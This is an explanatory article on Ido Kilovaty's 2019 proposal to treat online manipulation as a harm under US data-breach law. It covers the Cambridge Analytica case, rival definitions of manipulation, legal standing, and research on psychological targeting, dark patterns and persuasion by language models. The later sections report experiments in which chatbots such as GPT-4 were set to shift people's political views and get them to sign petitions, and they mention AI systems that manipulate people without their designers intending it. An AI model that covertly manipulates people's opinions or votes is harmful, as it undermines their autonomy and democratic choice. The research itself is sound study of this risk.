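# Ido Kilovaty's "Legally Cognizable Manipulation": data-breach law as a remedy for online manipulation

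## The article and the Cambridge Analytica case behind it

*Legally Cognizable Manipulation* (2019) is a law-review article by cybersecurity-law scholar Ido Kilovaty on what American data-breach law could do about online manipulation. Manipulation here means, roughly, influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Kilovaty argues that people who obtain other people's data now use it to influence them as well as to steal from them, while courts and regulators dealing with data breaches mostly look for identity theft and fraud. He wants them to consider that influence too, and thinks existing law gives them much of what they need to do so.

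The argument in the abstract starts from a change in how taken data can be used. A thief can spend money with a stolen card number, whereas an analyst with the right software can use a record of what someone reads, likes and fears to estimate how that person thinks and what might influence them. Kilovaty concentrates on voters, writing that political groups and foreign adversaries study their personality traits and send each one tailored information or misinformation. He regards this as an immediate danger to autonomy, privacy and democracy. That judgement depends partly on how well the techniques work.

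Kilovaty contrasts this with what he calls the "narrow approach" of the courts, which aims to remedy harm that has already materialised as identity theft or fraud. He thinks this approach runs against the purpose of data-breach law, which in his account is to protect individuals by narrowing the gap between what companies and consumers know. A company can find out what data it held and who took it, which its customers usually cannot do. If the purpose is to narrow that gap, there is no obvious reason to limit remedies to financial losses. He expects that legislators will eventually need to write new rules, and presents existing data-breach law as something to rely on in the meantime.

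The Berkeley Technology Law Journal published the article in volume 34, issue 2. Kilovaty was then at the University of Tulsa College of Law, which he had joined after two years as a research scholar at Yale Law School, according to his profile at New America, a think tank where he held a cybersecurity fellowship. He had already written about the use of leaked documents to interfere in elections. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, lists him as an associate professor at the University of Arkansas School of Law.

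### What Cambridge Analytica did

The abstract names no company, but it describes the practice that made Cambridge Analytica notorious in March 2018, about a year before the article came out. Cambridge Analytica was a political consulting firm that offered voter profiling to American campaigns. The fullest step-by-step account is *Opinion of the Commission*, a decision by Commissioner Phillips of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The firm was bankrupt and never answered the charges, so the Commission took the facts as its own staff had alleged them. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined some 700 terabytes of material, part of it seized under warrant, so its account does not rely on unanswered allegations. Its final letter to Parliament, ICO (2020), agrees with the FTC's decision on most points.

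Around the start of 2014, the firm learned that psychologists at the University of Cambridge could predict personality from the public Facebook pages a person had "liked". It approached Aleksandr Kogan, a lecturer in the university's psychology department, whose existing Facebook app was more useful to it than his expertise. Facebook announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to data about their users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year, so Kogan could still collect data that a new app could not. In May he asked Facebook to extend his access beyond that year. The ICO found that Facebook refused but left the app running through the grace period.

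On 4 June 2014 Kogan's new company, Global Science Research, signed a contract with SCL Elections, Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate. Global Science Research would gather Facebook data on people in 11 US states, give each person a personality score, match the scores to voter records that SCL supplied, and return the results to SCL. SCL and Cambridge Analytica paid the costs of more than $500,000.

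The quiz ran that summer. A survey company recruited Americans in four waves and paid each a few dollars to answer questions about personality and politics. The survey included a request for permission to collect their Facebook data, and about half refused. The organisers then added a false promise that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information". In fact, the app took each user's Facebook ID, a permanent number that links to the person's profile. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people in the United States gave the app access to their data.

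The app also collected data from the quiz takers' friends, who had never seen the quiz. It took each friend's name, gender, birth date, current city and page likes, unless the friend had turned off such sharing in Facebook's privacy settings. According to Phillips, this added 50 to 65 million people. Kogan's company then gave the data to the firm in stages. A second contract, in January 2015, covered the other 39 states, and by May 2015 Kogan's company had also handed over the Facebook data it had used to build its scoring method.

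Cambridge Analytica wanted this data for political advertising. SCL merged the scores into a large database of voter files and commercial data, then looked for clusters of similar people whom a campaign could target. How far the firm got with this is less certain than popular accounts suggest. *Blown To Bits*, a textbook by Abelson, Ledeen and colleagues, reports that the firm used the harvested information to help Donald Trump's 2016 campaign choose audiences for advertisements and plan the candidate's travel. The ICO, which had the servers, gave a more cautious account that deserves more trust. It described use of the data in the 2016 presidential election as suspected, and could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had drawn on Kogan's data. It also concluded that the data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because what Kogan passed on concerned American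 voters.

Facebook learned of the transfer in 2015, removed the app and demanded that everyone involved delete the data. It received assurances that they had, according to KQED's *Facebook Suspends Political Data Firm Used in Trump Campaign*, but heard in March 2018 that these might be untrue. It suspended the firm on 16 March. The next day, its deputy general counsel added a paragraph to the announcement, *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*, calling the claim of a data breach "completely false" (Grewal, 2018). Grewal said that everyone involved had consented and that nobody had infiltrated a system or stolen a password.

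Nobody broke into Facebook's systems or stole passwords, but users had not consented in any ordinary sense, since nobody had asked the quiz-takers' friends and the quiz-takers themselves had agreed on the basis of a false promise. Facebook complained that Kogan had broken its rules by passing the data on. *The Cambridge Analytica Revelations Show Why Data Privacy is an Essential Right* (Meyerson, 2018), a software engineer's guest post on a Harvard law journal's website, compares the episode to a house whose owner left the door open by design, so that a stranger could walk in and copy the papers. Whether that counts as a breach depends on the wording of the statute, which is a difficulty for Kilovaty's proposal because a remedy in data-breach law requires a breach.

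### Why the totals differ

Reports of the case give figures from 30 million to 87 million people, mostly because they count different things.

Press reports in March 2018 put the number of people affected at about 50 million. Abelson and colleagues reach a similar figure by multiplying 270,000 installations of the quiz by an average of 200 friends each, which makes 54 million. On 4 April Facebook's chief technology officer, Schroepfer (2018), raised the number to 87 million in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*, the company admitted that it did not know precisely what the app had shared or how many people it had affected, so it had estimated the maximum number of accounts that had installed the app or whose data might have gone to Cambridge Analytica.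 ICO reports about 300,000 installations worldwide, so 87 million would mean roughly 290 different friends for each one. About 70.5 million of the accounts were American, although Meyerson and others placed all 87 million in the United States.

The lowest figure is 30 million. Phillips says the firm could identify at least that many US consumers, and the ICO gives roughly the same number for the registered voters whose data reached SCL. This figure is probably the most relevant to Kilovaty's argument, because a campaign can send a tailored message only to someone it can find, and Cambridge Analytica had little use for a personality score it could not match to a voter.

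### From page likes to an advertisement

Psychographic profiling infers personality traits, attitudes and vulnerabilities from data about a person. The term is modelled on "demographic" profiling, which sorts people by characteristics such as age or gender. Kogan's scores used a standard psychological scale with five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

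To build such a profile, an analyst first needs some people whose personality test results and likes are both available. Kogan got the quiz-takers' trait scores from their answers and their likes from Facebook, then trained an algorithm to find which likes tended to go with which scores. The algorithm could then score people from their likes alone. This made the friends' data useful, because Kogan could score tens of millions of people who had never taken the quiz. He generally wanted at least ten liked pages before he had confidence in a score.

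In one example Phillips mentions from the original research, someone who liked the pages for the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days*, for George W. Bush, and for rap and hip-hop was likely to have a conservative and conventional personality. The prediction comes from the combination, since the hip-hop page alone would hardly suggest it. Suppose a woman who never took the quiz has liked those three pages and a dozen others. The algorithm gives her a low score for openness. Her name, birth date and city match an entry in the voter file, which shows that she votes in some elections and skips others. A campaign against a local planning reform groups her with similar voters and shows them an advertisement about keeping the town the way their parents knew it. A neighbour with a high score for openness sees a different advertisement, about the better plan that the council turned down. Neither knows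 that the other advertisement exists, or why she was shown hers.

The score in the middle of this chain is a guess. The ICO thought the firm's predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data than for those in it, and it found that some of the firm's own staff doubted their reliability. The training data came from the quiz-takers, who made up less than one per cent of the 30 million people in the file, so the ICO's concern about accuracy applies to nearly everyone in it.

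### Data-breach law, harm and standing

American statutes generally define a data breach as unauthorised access to or acquisition of protected personal information, though the exact definition varies. Legal scholars sometimes use the term more loosely. *Economic Justice via Public Insurance*, an article in the California Law Review, defines it as the improper exposure of consumers' personal information held in corporate databases. That definition would fit Cambridge Analytica more easily than one that depends on whether access was authorised.

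Several bodies of law govern data breaches in the United States. Kilovaty's later article *Psychological Data Breach Harms* (2021) lists the main ones. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the federal law against hacking. Data security laws require companies to protect the information they hold, and notification laws require them to tell people when they have lost it. The FTC can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. People can also sue the breached company for compensation, often for negligence. Kilovaty finds that the statutes and the FTC's enforcement generally recognise only financial harm. He adds that companies often need not even disclose a breach that is unlikely to cause financial harm later. People whose data was used only to influence them might therefore never learn of the breach.

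A "cognizable" harm, in the sense used in the 2019 article's title, is an injury that a court or statute accepts as a ground for legal relief. Many real injuries don't qualify. A friend's betrayal, for example, may hurt more than the theft of a wallet, but only the theft would give you a legal claim. By calling manipulation legally cognizable, Kilovaty is proposing that the law recognize it as a harm and offer relief for it.

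A plaintiff in a US federal court must first establish standing by showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. Otherwise, the judge dismisses the case without deciding who was right. Plaintiffs in data-breach suits therefore have to prove harm twice, once to get into court and again to establish the claim itself. When Kilovaty was writing, courts were reaching wildly inconsistent conclusions in these suits, and most dismissed them for failure to allege harm, according to *Risk and Anxiety*, a 2018 article by the privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron. In *Privacy as Pretense* (2023), Muhawe and Bashir studied federal data-privacy litigation from 2000 to 2020 and found that close to 60% of cases were dismissed because the plaintiffs could not show the injury that standing requires.

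The Supreme Court has since made the test stricter. According to Citron and Solove (2022), its decisions in *Spokeo v. Robins* and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* allow judges to dismiss privacy claims even where Congress has decided that the harm deserves a remedy. *TransUnion* was decided in 2021, after Kilovaty's article was published.

One of the Facebook friends in Kogan's data would have struggled to meet either version of the test, because she had lost no money and nobody had opened an account in her name. She would also have had to show that the data had some effect on her, when even a regulator with the firm's servers could not connect it to a particular campaign.

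The FTC did not need a plaintiff with standing, and it won its case against Cambridge Analytica. But it charged the firm only with deception, for the false promise in the quiz and for two false claims about its participation in a transatlantic privacy programme. None of the three counts concerned the firm's attempts to influence voters.

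## How the article defines manipulation and its harms

A court that wanted to treat the manipulation of voters as a harm would first have to distinguish it from ordinary campaigning, since every campaign tries to change minds. Kilovaty writes that manipulation impairs people's ability to form independent and informed opinions and decisions, and deprives them of agency by "distorting and perverting the way in which individuals typically make decisions" (p. 469, quoted in Citron and Solove, *Privacy Harms*).

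This definition describes an effect on a person without specifying how anyone causes it. That suits a lawyer looking for an injury, but it separates manipulation from strong persuasion rather poorly. Suppose a woman has always voted as her parents did, until a friend goes through both manifestos with her and changes her mind. The friend has changed how she typically decides, and has probably left her better informed. A rousing speech might also change how she decides without informing her, yet most people would still call it persuasive. The word "typically" can also make the definition too narrow, because someone who usually votes out of fear is deciding in her typical way when an advertisement frightens her.

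Other passages narrow the idea. Kilovaty's abstract adds a method and a purpose by describing senders of tailored messages who intend to exploit voters' weaknesses. *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice* (Martin, 2022) quotes a line from page 466 in which Kilovaty calls manipulation "not an absolute evil" and says that it depends on whether the interests of the manipulator and the subject align. A court following him might therefore have to decide whether someone had manipulated the plaintiff, and then whether the manipulation was bad for her.

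### Other ways to draw the line

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes a similar problem in medicine. Medical ethicists widely agree that manipulation undermines a patient's consent, but they agree far less about which influences are manipulative.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers an effort to influence people manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection and deliberation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, object that "sufficiently" contains a hidden moral judgement. Sunstein accepts that rescuers might be justified in manipulating a kidnapper to free a victim. But if they were justified, they presumably engaged the kidnapper's capacity for reflection as much as they owed him, so by Sunstein's test they did not manipulate him. Susser and colleagues would rather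 say that the rescuers did manipulate him and that the result was worth it.

Their own account centres on hiddenness. Someone who persuades you openly offers reasons or incentives, and someone who coerces you removes your acceptable alternatives, usually with your full knowledge. In both cases you can still see what is happening and decide how to respond. A manipulator interferes with how you make the decision, which is possible only while you are unaware of the influence or misunderstand it.

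Their example is a person who loves martinis but should not drink. If his friends parade martinis in front of him, he knows what they are doing and can weigh whether to give in. Other friends, who want him to stay sober, post articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know he will see them. He decides not to drink, unaware that anyone planned it. Susser and colleagues count the articles as manipulation and the martinis as mere temptation, even though the articles led him to the better decision.

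On this account, the only strict requirement for manipulation is that the influence be intentionally hidden. Manipulators usually make hidden influence work by exploiting a weakness, and targeting the influence at a particular person makes it more effective.

Sunstein doubts that anyone can say what has to be out in the open. Susser and colleagues think a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets need not also explain the psychology of fright, because a smoker can guess roughly why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to require the pictures, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead. Whether an influence is hidden depends on whether people's ordinary assumptions about it are reliable.

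Klenk (2021), a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, objects that manipulation can be overt. In his view, manipulators are characteristically careless about whether their influence gives the other person good reasons, and they can be careless openly or covertly. Earlier philosophers had given examples of overt manipulation, such as the blatant guilt trip, or the employee who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink so that he can beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues reply that if she cannot resist, the employee has coerced her, and if she can, she has merely acted on bad reasons. This reply seems too simple, because the employee has threatened nobody and few people would describe what he did as persuasion.

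After surveying other definitions, the law professor Shaun Spencer defined manipulation as an intentional attempt to influence someone's behaviour by exploiting a bias or vulnerability. His definition doesn't require the attempt to be hidden. Martin, who works on the ethics of technology, has the most demanding test. Her "targeted manipulation" requires that a firm covertly exploit a particular person's vulnerabilities and that its interests diverge from that person's. To show why secrecy is needed, she gives the example of a seller who tells a customer that it chose her for an advertisement because she seemed diabetic and unusually tired. The customer would probably be outraged and walk away.

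Martin also rejects definitions based on whether a manipulator has bypassed someone's rational decision-making, and she lists Kilovaty among the scholars who use one. Few people decide in the way researchers call rational, so under such a definition almost any decision might count as the product of manipulation. This is a fair objection to rationality as a standard, but it is weaker against the passage on page 469, which uses how people typically decide as the comparison.

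Spencer, like Susser and colleagues, requires intent, which fits some automated systems badly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, consider AI systems that might manipulate people without their designers intending it. Zarsky (2019), in *Privacy and Manipulation in the Digital Age*, points out that even without advanced AI, a large firm can try many versions of an interface and keep the most effective one without understanding why it works. This can happen without anyone at the firm choosing a weakness to exploit. A definition based on effects, like the one on page 469, covers such a case more easily.

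### An advertisement for an anxious voter

Suppose a candidate for sheriff runs an advertisement with an accurate local burglary figure and a photograph of a smashed back door. His campaign shows it to a woman whose page likes suggest she is unusually anxious. Her calmer neighbour sees an advertisement about his staffing plan instead. Both advertisements carry his name. The woman had been leaning towards his rival, but she changes her mind.

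The advertisement is most clearly manipulation under Spencer's definition, because the campaign chose the photograph to play on the voter's anxiety. Susser and colleagues would agree, because she knows that a candidate wants her vote but not that he chose this advertisement because she is anxious. They classify Cambridge Analytica's practices as manipulative for much the same reason. The answer is more qualified under Sunstein's test, because the burglary figure gives her something to think about and the photograph mostly does not. That answer would probably be the same if the candidate had shown the advertisement to everybody on television.

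Under Kilovaty's wording on page 469, the answer depends on how the voter would otherwise have decided. Martin's test depends on whether the candidate's interests diverge from hers, which is harder to determine in an election than in a shop. A shopper who buys something she does not need has lost money, but a voter who cares most about burglary may be well served by the candidate who frightened her. Kilovaty's remark about aligned interests raises the same difficulty, and in a lawsuit a judge might have to rule on which candidate was good for the plaintiff.

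An honest label could tell her that she is seeing the advertisement because the campaign thinks she worries more than most people. For Susser and colleagues and for Martin, the label would remove the manipulation, because the campaign would no longer be hiding anything that matters. On Spencer's definition, the campaign would still be manipulating her because it would still be exploiting her anxiety, and Klenk could also still call it manipulation. Kilovaty's article says that informing people may weaken manipulation, an idea Martin credits to the law professor Ryan Calo. "Weaken" is probably the right word, since an anxious person who reads the label may still be frightened.

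Finally, suppose there is no label and she scrolls past without looking. Spencer's definition still applies, since it covers attempts. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation occurs only if it affects the target's decision, much as deceiving someone requires giving them a false belief. Because such effects are hard to establish, they mostly discuss "manipulative practices", which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Kilovaty's wording again requires an effect, so it does not cover this case.

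This last difference probably matters most for a legal remedy. If the law defines manipulation by its effects, a plaintiff has an injury to complain of, but she must show that the manipulation affected her. If the law defines it as an attempt, she might be able to prove her case with the campaign's files, but she may have no injury.

### Who bears the three harms

Kilovaty names harms to autonomy, privacy and democracy. These harms fall on different groups of people, and some would be much easier for an individual to prove than others.

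The harm to autonomy falls on the voter whom the advertisement influenced. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser and his co-authors say manipulation harms autonomy in two ways. It leads us to pursue ends we did not choose, and to act for reasons we have not endorsed. A woman who would have voted for the sheriff anyway might therefore still have a complaint if the campaign had covertly supplied her reason for doing so. She would find this very hard to show, because the influence works by escaping her notice.

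People report something like this harm. Wu et al. (2023) surveyed 420 people about online advertising based on their behaviour, asking each to describe a recent experience that had violated their privacy and affected them personally. Loss of autonomy and psychological distress were among the four main kinds of harm they described. Because the researchers asked specifically for bad experiences, the survey cannot show how common these are. Someone may also feel a loss of control even if an advertisement did not change their decision.

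The harm to privacy affects more people, because it includes everyone whose data the firm took and scored, even those who never saw an advertisement. Part of the harm comes from what the firm infers. Martin describes companies that use mundane records, such as browsing and shopping histories, to predict whether someone is depressed or addicted to alcohol. A person can therefore lose privacy over something she has never told anyone. This is the easiest of the three harms to show for an identifiable individual, since it depends only on whether the firm's database contains a record about her. But she suffers it even if nobody ever tries to influence her, so proving it does little to show that manipulation harmed her too.

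The harm to democracy extends to people who were never profiled. Burkell and Regan (2019), in *Voter preferences, voter manipulation, voter analytics*, argue that political advertisements aimed at the non-rational vulnerabilities revealed by profiling create an unfair system and warrant new policy. Narrow targeting also weakens public debate. Martin observes that some advertisements in the 2016 presidential campaigns reached only people they might sway, so those who might have spotted the inaccuracies never saw them. Such targeting would damage an election even if it changed few votes. But a single voter would probably struggle to claim this harm as her own, since every other voter shares it. A regulator or legislature seems better placed to address it than a private plaintiff.

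### Manipulation among the autonomy harms

Kilovaty's idea that manipulation is a harm fits into Citron and Solove's general classification of privacy harms. They identify seven kinds, including economic and reputational harm. Another is harm to autonomy, which they divide into coercion, manipulation, failure to inform, thwarted expectations, lack of control, and chilling effects, where people hold back from lawful activities.

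They quote Kilovaty's definition of manipulation and then several rival ones, without choosing between them. Their own definition is "undue influence" over a person's behaviour or decision-making, and "undue" leaves as much to a judge's discretion as Sunstein's "sufficiently". They admit that the line between acceptable and unacceptable influence is hard to draw and open to dispute. They expect courts to accept coercion readily as a harm, although they found few cases of it, and they consider manipulation less clear-cut.

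The scheme does offer Kilovaty some support. Citron and Solove cite an FTC policy statement under which trade practices cause substantial injury if they prevent consumers from effectively making their own decisions. The FTC has therefore already accepted something close to a harm to autonomy, at least in commerce. Their evidence of harm to society is weaker. They say Cambridge Analytica used personal data to influence both the 2016 presidential election and the Brexit referendum, although the ICO had ruled out any use of Kogan's data in the referendum.

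Two related categories of harm may fit the people in Kogan's data better than manipulation does, and neither requires proof that an advertisement changed anyone's mind. Thwarted expectations include broken promises about data, which would cover the quiz-takers his app misled. Lack of control includes being unable to prevent future misuse of one's data, which would cover their friends.

### Whether the law should intervene

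Zarsky sets out the arguments on both sides. He covers commerce but not politics, so his conclusions need some adjusting before they apply to the voters Kilovaty discusses.

He gives three reasons to intervene, starting with economic waste. If a seller manipulates someone into buying running shoes, she ends up with shoes she does not want, and the seller ends up with money that others would have put to better use. An economist might answer that the advertising changed her preferences, so she now does want the shoes. Zarsky responds by distinguishing passing wants from the wants people have about their own wants, such as the wish to be someone who saves money. Manipulation can satisfy a passing want while working against a deeper one.

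This leads to his argument from autonomy, that manipulation subjects a person's choices to someone else's preferences. He concedes that autonomy is a vague concept and always a matter of degree. His remaining argument is that manipulators treat people as means to an end. This argument applies even when the manipulation fails, but it may condemn too much. For example, Disney has tested different queues on its visitors without telling them, which people found annoying at worst.

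Zarsky's first argument against intervention is that the law usually presumes adults make up their own minds. Elections, contracts and markets all rest on that presumption, and judges are reluctant to depart from it. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down restrictions on mining prescription data, which drug companies were using to persuade doctors to prescribe expensive medicines. The Court described the doctors as "sophisticated and experienced" consumers, though Zarsky suspects that the marketing did sway them.

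In *Sorrell*, the Court also held that a state may not restrict expression because it is too persuasive, which illustrates the free-speech objection. Zarsky sees some room for exceptions, for example when lawyers solicit people who have just been injured. An exception for political advertising would be harder to defend, because American courts protect political speech more strongly than commercial speech.

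He is less convinced that rival manipulators will cancel one another out. Cautious lenders could warn the public about competitors' misleading credit-card offers, but they rarely do. Political opponents have a much stronger motive to expose each other, though they can hardly answer an advertisement they never see. People may also learn to resist manipulation over time, but firms will be learning too. Any ban would need a definition of manipulation, and a broad one could catch speech that society values.

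Zarsky still thinks that rules against manipulation deserve serious consideration, and suggests that they might eventually replace much of privacy law. Regulators would then focus less on how a firm obtained its data and more on how it used them. Such rules would cover a company that manipulates people with data it collected lawfully, whereas a remedy tied to a data breach would not. But Zarsky assumes that manipulation works, and he warns that entrepreneurs exaggerate their influence to attract investors and advertisers. In his view, regulation is probably justified only if the risk is substantial.

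## How well targeted and AI-driven persuasion works

In his abstract, Kilovaty describes online manipulation as an immediate danger because of its "volume, efficacy, and sophistication". Efficacy is the easiest of these to test, since researchers can show different messages to similar people and compare the results. The source of that efficacy also matters for his proposal. Suppose a chatbot moves a voter's opinion by ten points when it knows her age, party and worries, and by nine when it knows nothing about her. Someone who stole her data would gain only one point of influence from it. The other nine would come from the chatbot's arguments, which don't depend on the data that breach law protects.

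### Advertisements matched to personality

When Kilovaty was writing, the best-known field evidence came from Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. They ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook. Advertisers there could target people who had liked particular pages but could not target by personality, so the researchers used a database of likes and personality scores to pick pages whose fans were unusually extraverted or introverted. For example, the introverted audience included people who liked "Stargate", and the extraverted audience included people who liked "Making People Laugh".

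Their largest campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to about 3.1 million women over seven days. Some women saw advertisements written for their own personality type, while others saw ones written for the opposite type. Women who saw a matching advertisement were no more likely to click on it, but they were 1.54 times as likely to buy something. Only 390 women bought anything. The matching advertisements produced about 15 purchases per 100,000 women and the mismatched ones about 10, a difference of one purchase for every 19,000 women reached.

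A campaign for a crossword app showed 84,000 people advertisements that either matched or mismatched their openness to experience. Matching made people 1.31 times as likely to install the app, mainly because of its effect on people low in openness. The last campaign, for a puzzle game, compared the company's usual advertisement with one written for introverts, who were common in the game's existing audience. Among 534,000 people, 0.32% of those shown the usual advertisement installed the game, compared with 0.37% of those shown the tailored one. This was the smallest gain of the three, but it is probably the most informative for a campaign deciding whether to pay for profiling, because the other two campaigns used mismatched advertisements as the comparison, and these may have put people off.

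Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the campaigns were not properly randomised. Facebook's software chooses which members of an audience see each advertisement, and it favours those it predicts will respond. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people, and a difference in sales may be due to the people rather than the wording. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes research that found the same problem in advertising platforms' comparison tools. There is some reason to suspect it in the crossword campaign, where the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people low in openness and the mismatched one only 8,926. Random assignment with equal odds would have produced similar numbers for both.

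Later evidence suggests that targeting works less well than Matz and colleagues estimated. They thought their estimates were conservative because they had judged each person by a single like. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, combined 41 studies and found that digital records predict only about 5% of the variation in personality, a correlation of roughly 0.2. An algorithm meant to pick out anxious voters will therefore also pick many who are not anxious. Tailoring messages to personality had negligible effects on behaviour. After the researchers controlled for flaws in the studies, the combined effect of predicting personality and tailoring the message was close to zero. Their review concerns consumers, but it is hard to see why the predictions would be better for voters.

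The ICO's findings on Cambridge Analytica's methods also count against "sophistication". The firm's analysts mostly used free, widely available software, trying several standard algorithms on each dataset and keeping whichever predicted best. The ICO saw no sign of proprietary technology. It thought the firm had probably exaggerated in advertising that it held more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans, and it found that staff were worried about their leaders' public claims. This fits Zarsky's warning that entrepreneurs overstate their influence. However, the ICO studied how the firm processed data and did not measure whether any advertisement changed a vote. Ordinary methods are also easy to copy, which gives some support to Kilovaty's point about volume.

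### What a language model gains from personal data

A campaign that targets people by personality needs a different advertisement for each personality type, which used to limit how many types it could target. A language model can write a new argument for every voter and respond to their objections.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions online for about ten minutes, some against GPT-4 and some against each other. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with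 personal data than against a human without it.

This figure combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data. GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds by 21.9% over a human, and giving it the data raised them by a further 48.7% (odds multiply, so 1.219 × 1.487 ≈ 1.81). *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly cites the combined figure as the advantage over a persuader without personal data.

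Neither of these gains is statistically significant on its own. For personal data, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The original article reported this comparison as significant because of a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed the error in *Author Correction* and withdrew the claim that GPT-4 with personal data had outperformed GPT-4 without it. The experiment was probably too small to settle the question. Human debaters who received the same six facts did no better than those who did not.

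In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had instructed to persuade in most of the conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Conversations in which the model tried to persuade moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

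The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. They gave the model each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on past conversations together with facts about the people in them, and trained another model to choose the reply most likely to persuade the participant. On average, personal data added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point. Personal data therefore accounted for less than a twentieth of the typical effect.

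Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped much more, adding 2.29 points over simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some instructions drawn from the psychology of persuasion did worse than that basic instruction to be persuasive. A chatbot with no access to anyone's data could therefore have achieved nearly all of the persuasion in this study. The researchers gave the models people's opinions and demographic details but not personality scores, so they did not directly test the kind of profiling that worries Kilovaty.

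Other experiments on tailored messages have produced conflicting results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in two American studies that targeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when they were matched to people's psychological profiles. It had 1,788 participants across seven sub-studies, or about 250 in each. The most likely explanation seems to be that matching gives a real but usually small advantage.

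There is also some evidence on whether disclosure would help. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* used political advertisements that had run on Facebook in the UK. Some participants saw a pop-up warning before the personality-targeted advertisements, but those advertisements kept their advantage. In a pilot with 565 people, the warning made them slightly less persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be chance. This gives little support to Kilovaty's hope that informing people may weaken manipulation.

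### Votes, petitions and paid attention

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* by Vargiu and Nai (2025), describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved support towards the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where people probably had weaker loyalties, the effect was at least 10 points.

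The model tailored its arguments to participants' stated political preferences, so these figures combine the gains from personal information and from the arguments. But providing facts was again one of the best predictors of success, and participants had supplied the personal information themselves.

Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied 14,779 UK adults. Some talked for about seven minutes with a model that tried to get them to sign a real petition, while a control group talked with a model about something non-political. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

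The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second, the fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. This somewhat weakens the case that personal data matters little to persuasion, because the finding that it adds less than half a point concerns opinions and may not hold for signing a petition or voting.

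The effect on signing in the petition study was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This suggests that a campaign would also gain from using personal data to identify its supporters, even if it then sent them all the same message. Experiments on tailoring don't measure this benefit, because they test only the advantage of fitting the words to the person. Cambridge Analytica's database included scores for party preference and voting frequency, which would have helped to identify supporters. However, a campaign can often estimate these from voter files and commercial data, without Facebook likes.

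The researchers in all these chatbot experiments paid people to take part, whereas a campaign would have to persuade busy voters to spend several minutes discussing politics with its software. Both Hackenburg studies identify this as a likely bottleneck. The models are also not obviously more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that models can match humans, depending heavily on how they are used. The models' main advantage to a campaign may be that it can run a million conversations at once.

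### An experiment with dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2019) reports a randomised experiment on 1,963 American adults. At the end of a survey about privacy, the researchers told participants they had been enrolled in identity-theft protection, free for six months and then for a monthly fee. The plan did not exist, but the researchers wanted participants to believe they would have to pay unless they declined.

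The control group saw two plain buttons, "Accept" and "Decline", and 11.3% accepted. Another group saw mild dark patterns, starting with a choice between "Accept and continue (recommended)", which was already selected, and "Other options". Those who chose "Other options" had to say they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason. In this group 25.8% accepted, about three-quarters of them on the opening screen. A third group also had to sit through pages of frightening information with a countdown timer and answer a deliberately confusing question, and 41.9% accepted. Some people in this group gave up partway, and counting them as refusals lowers the figure to 37%.

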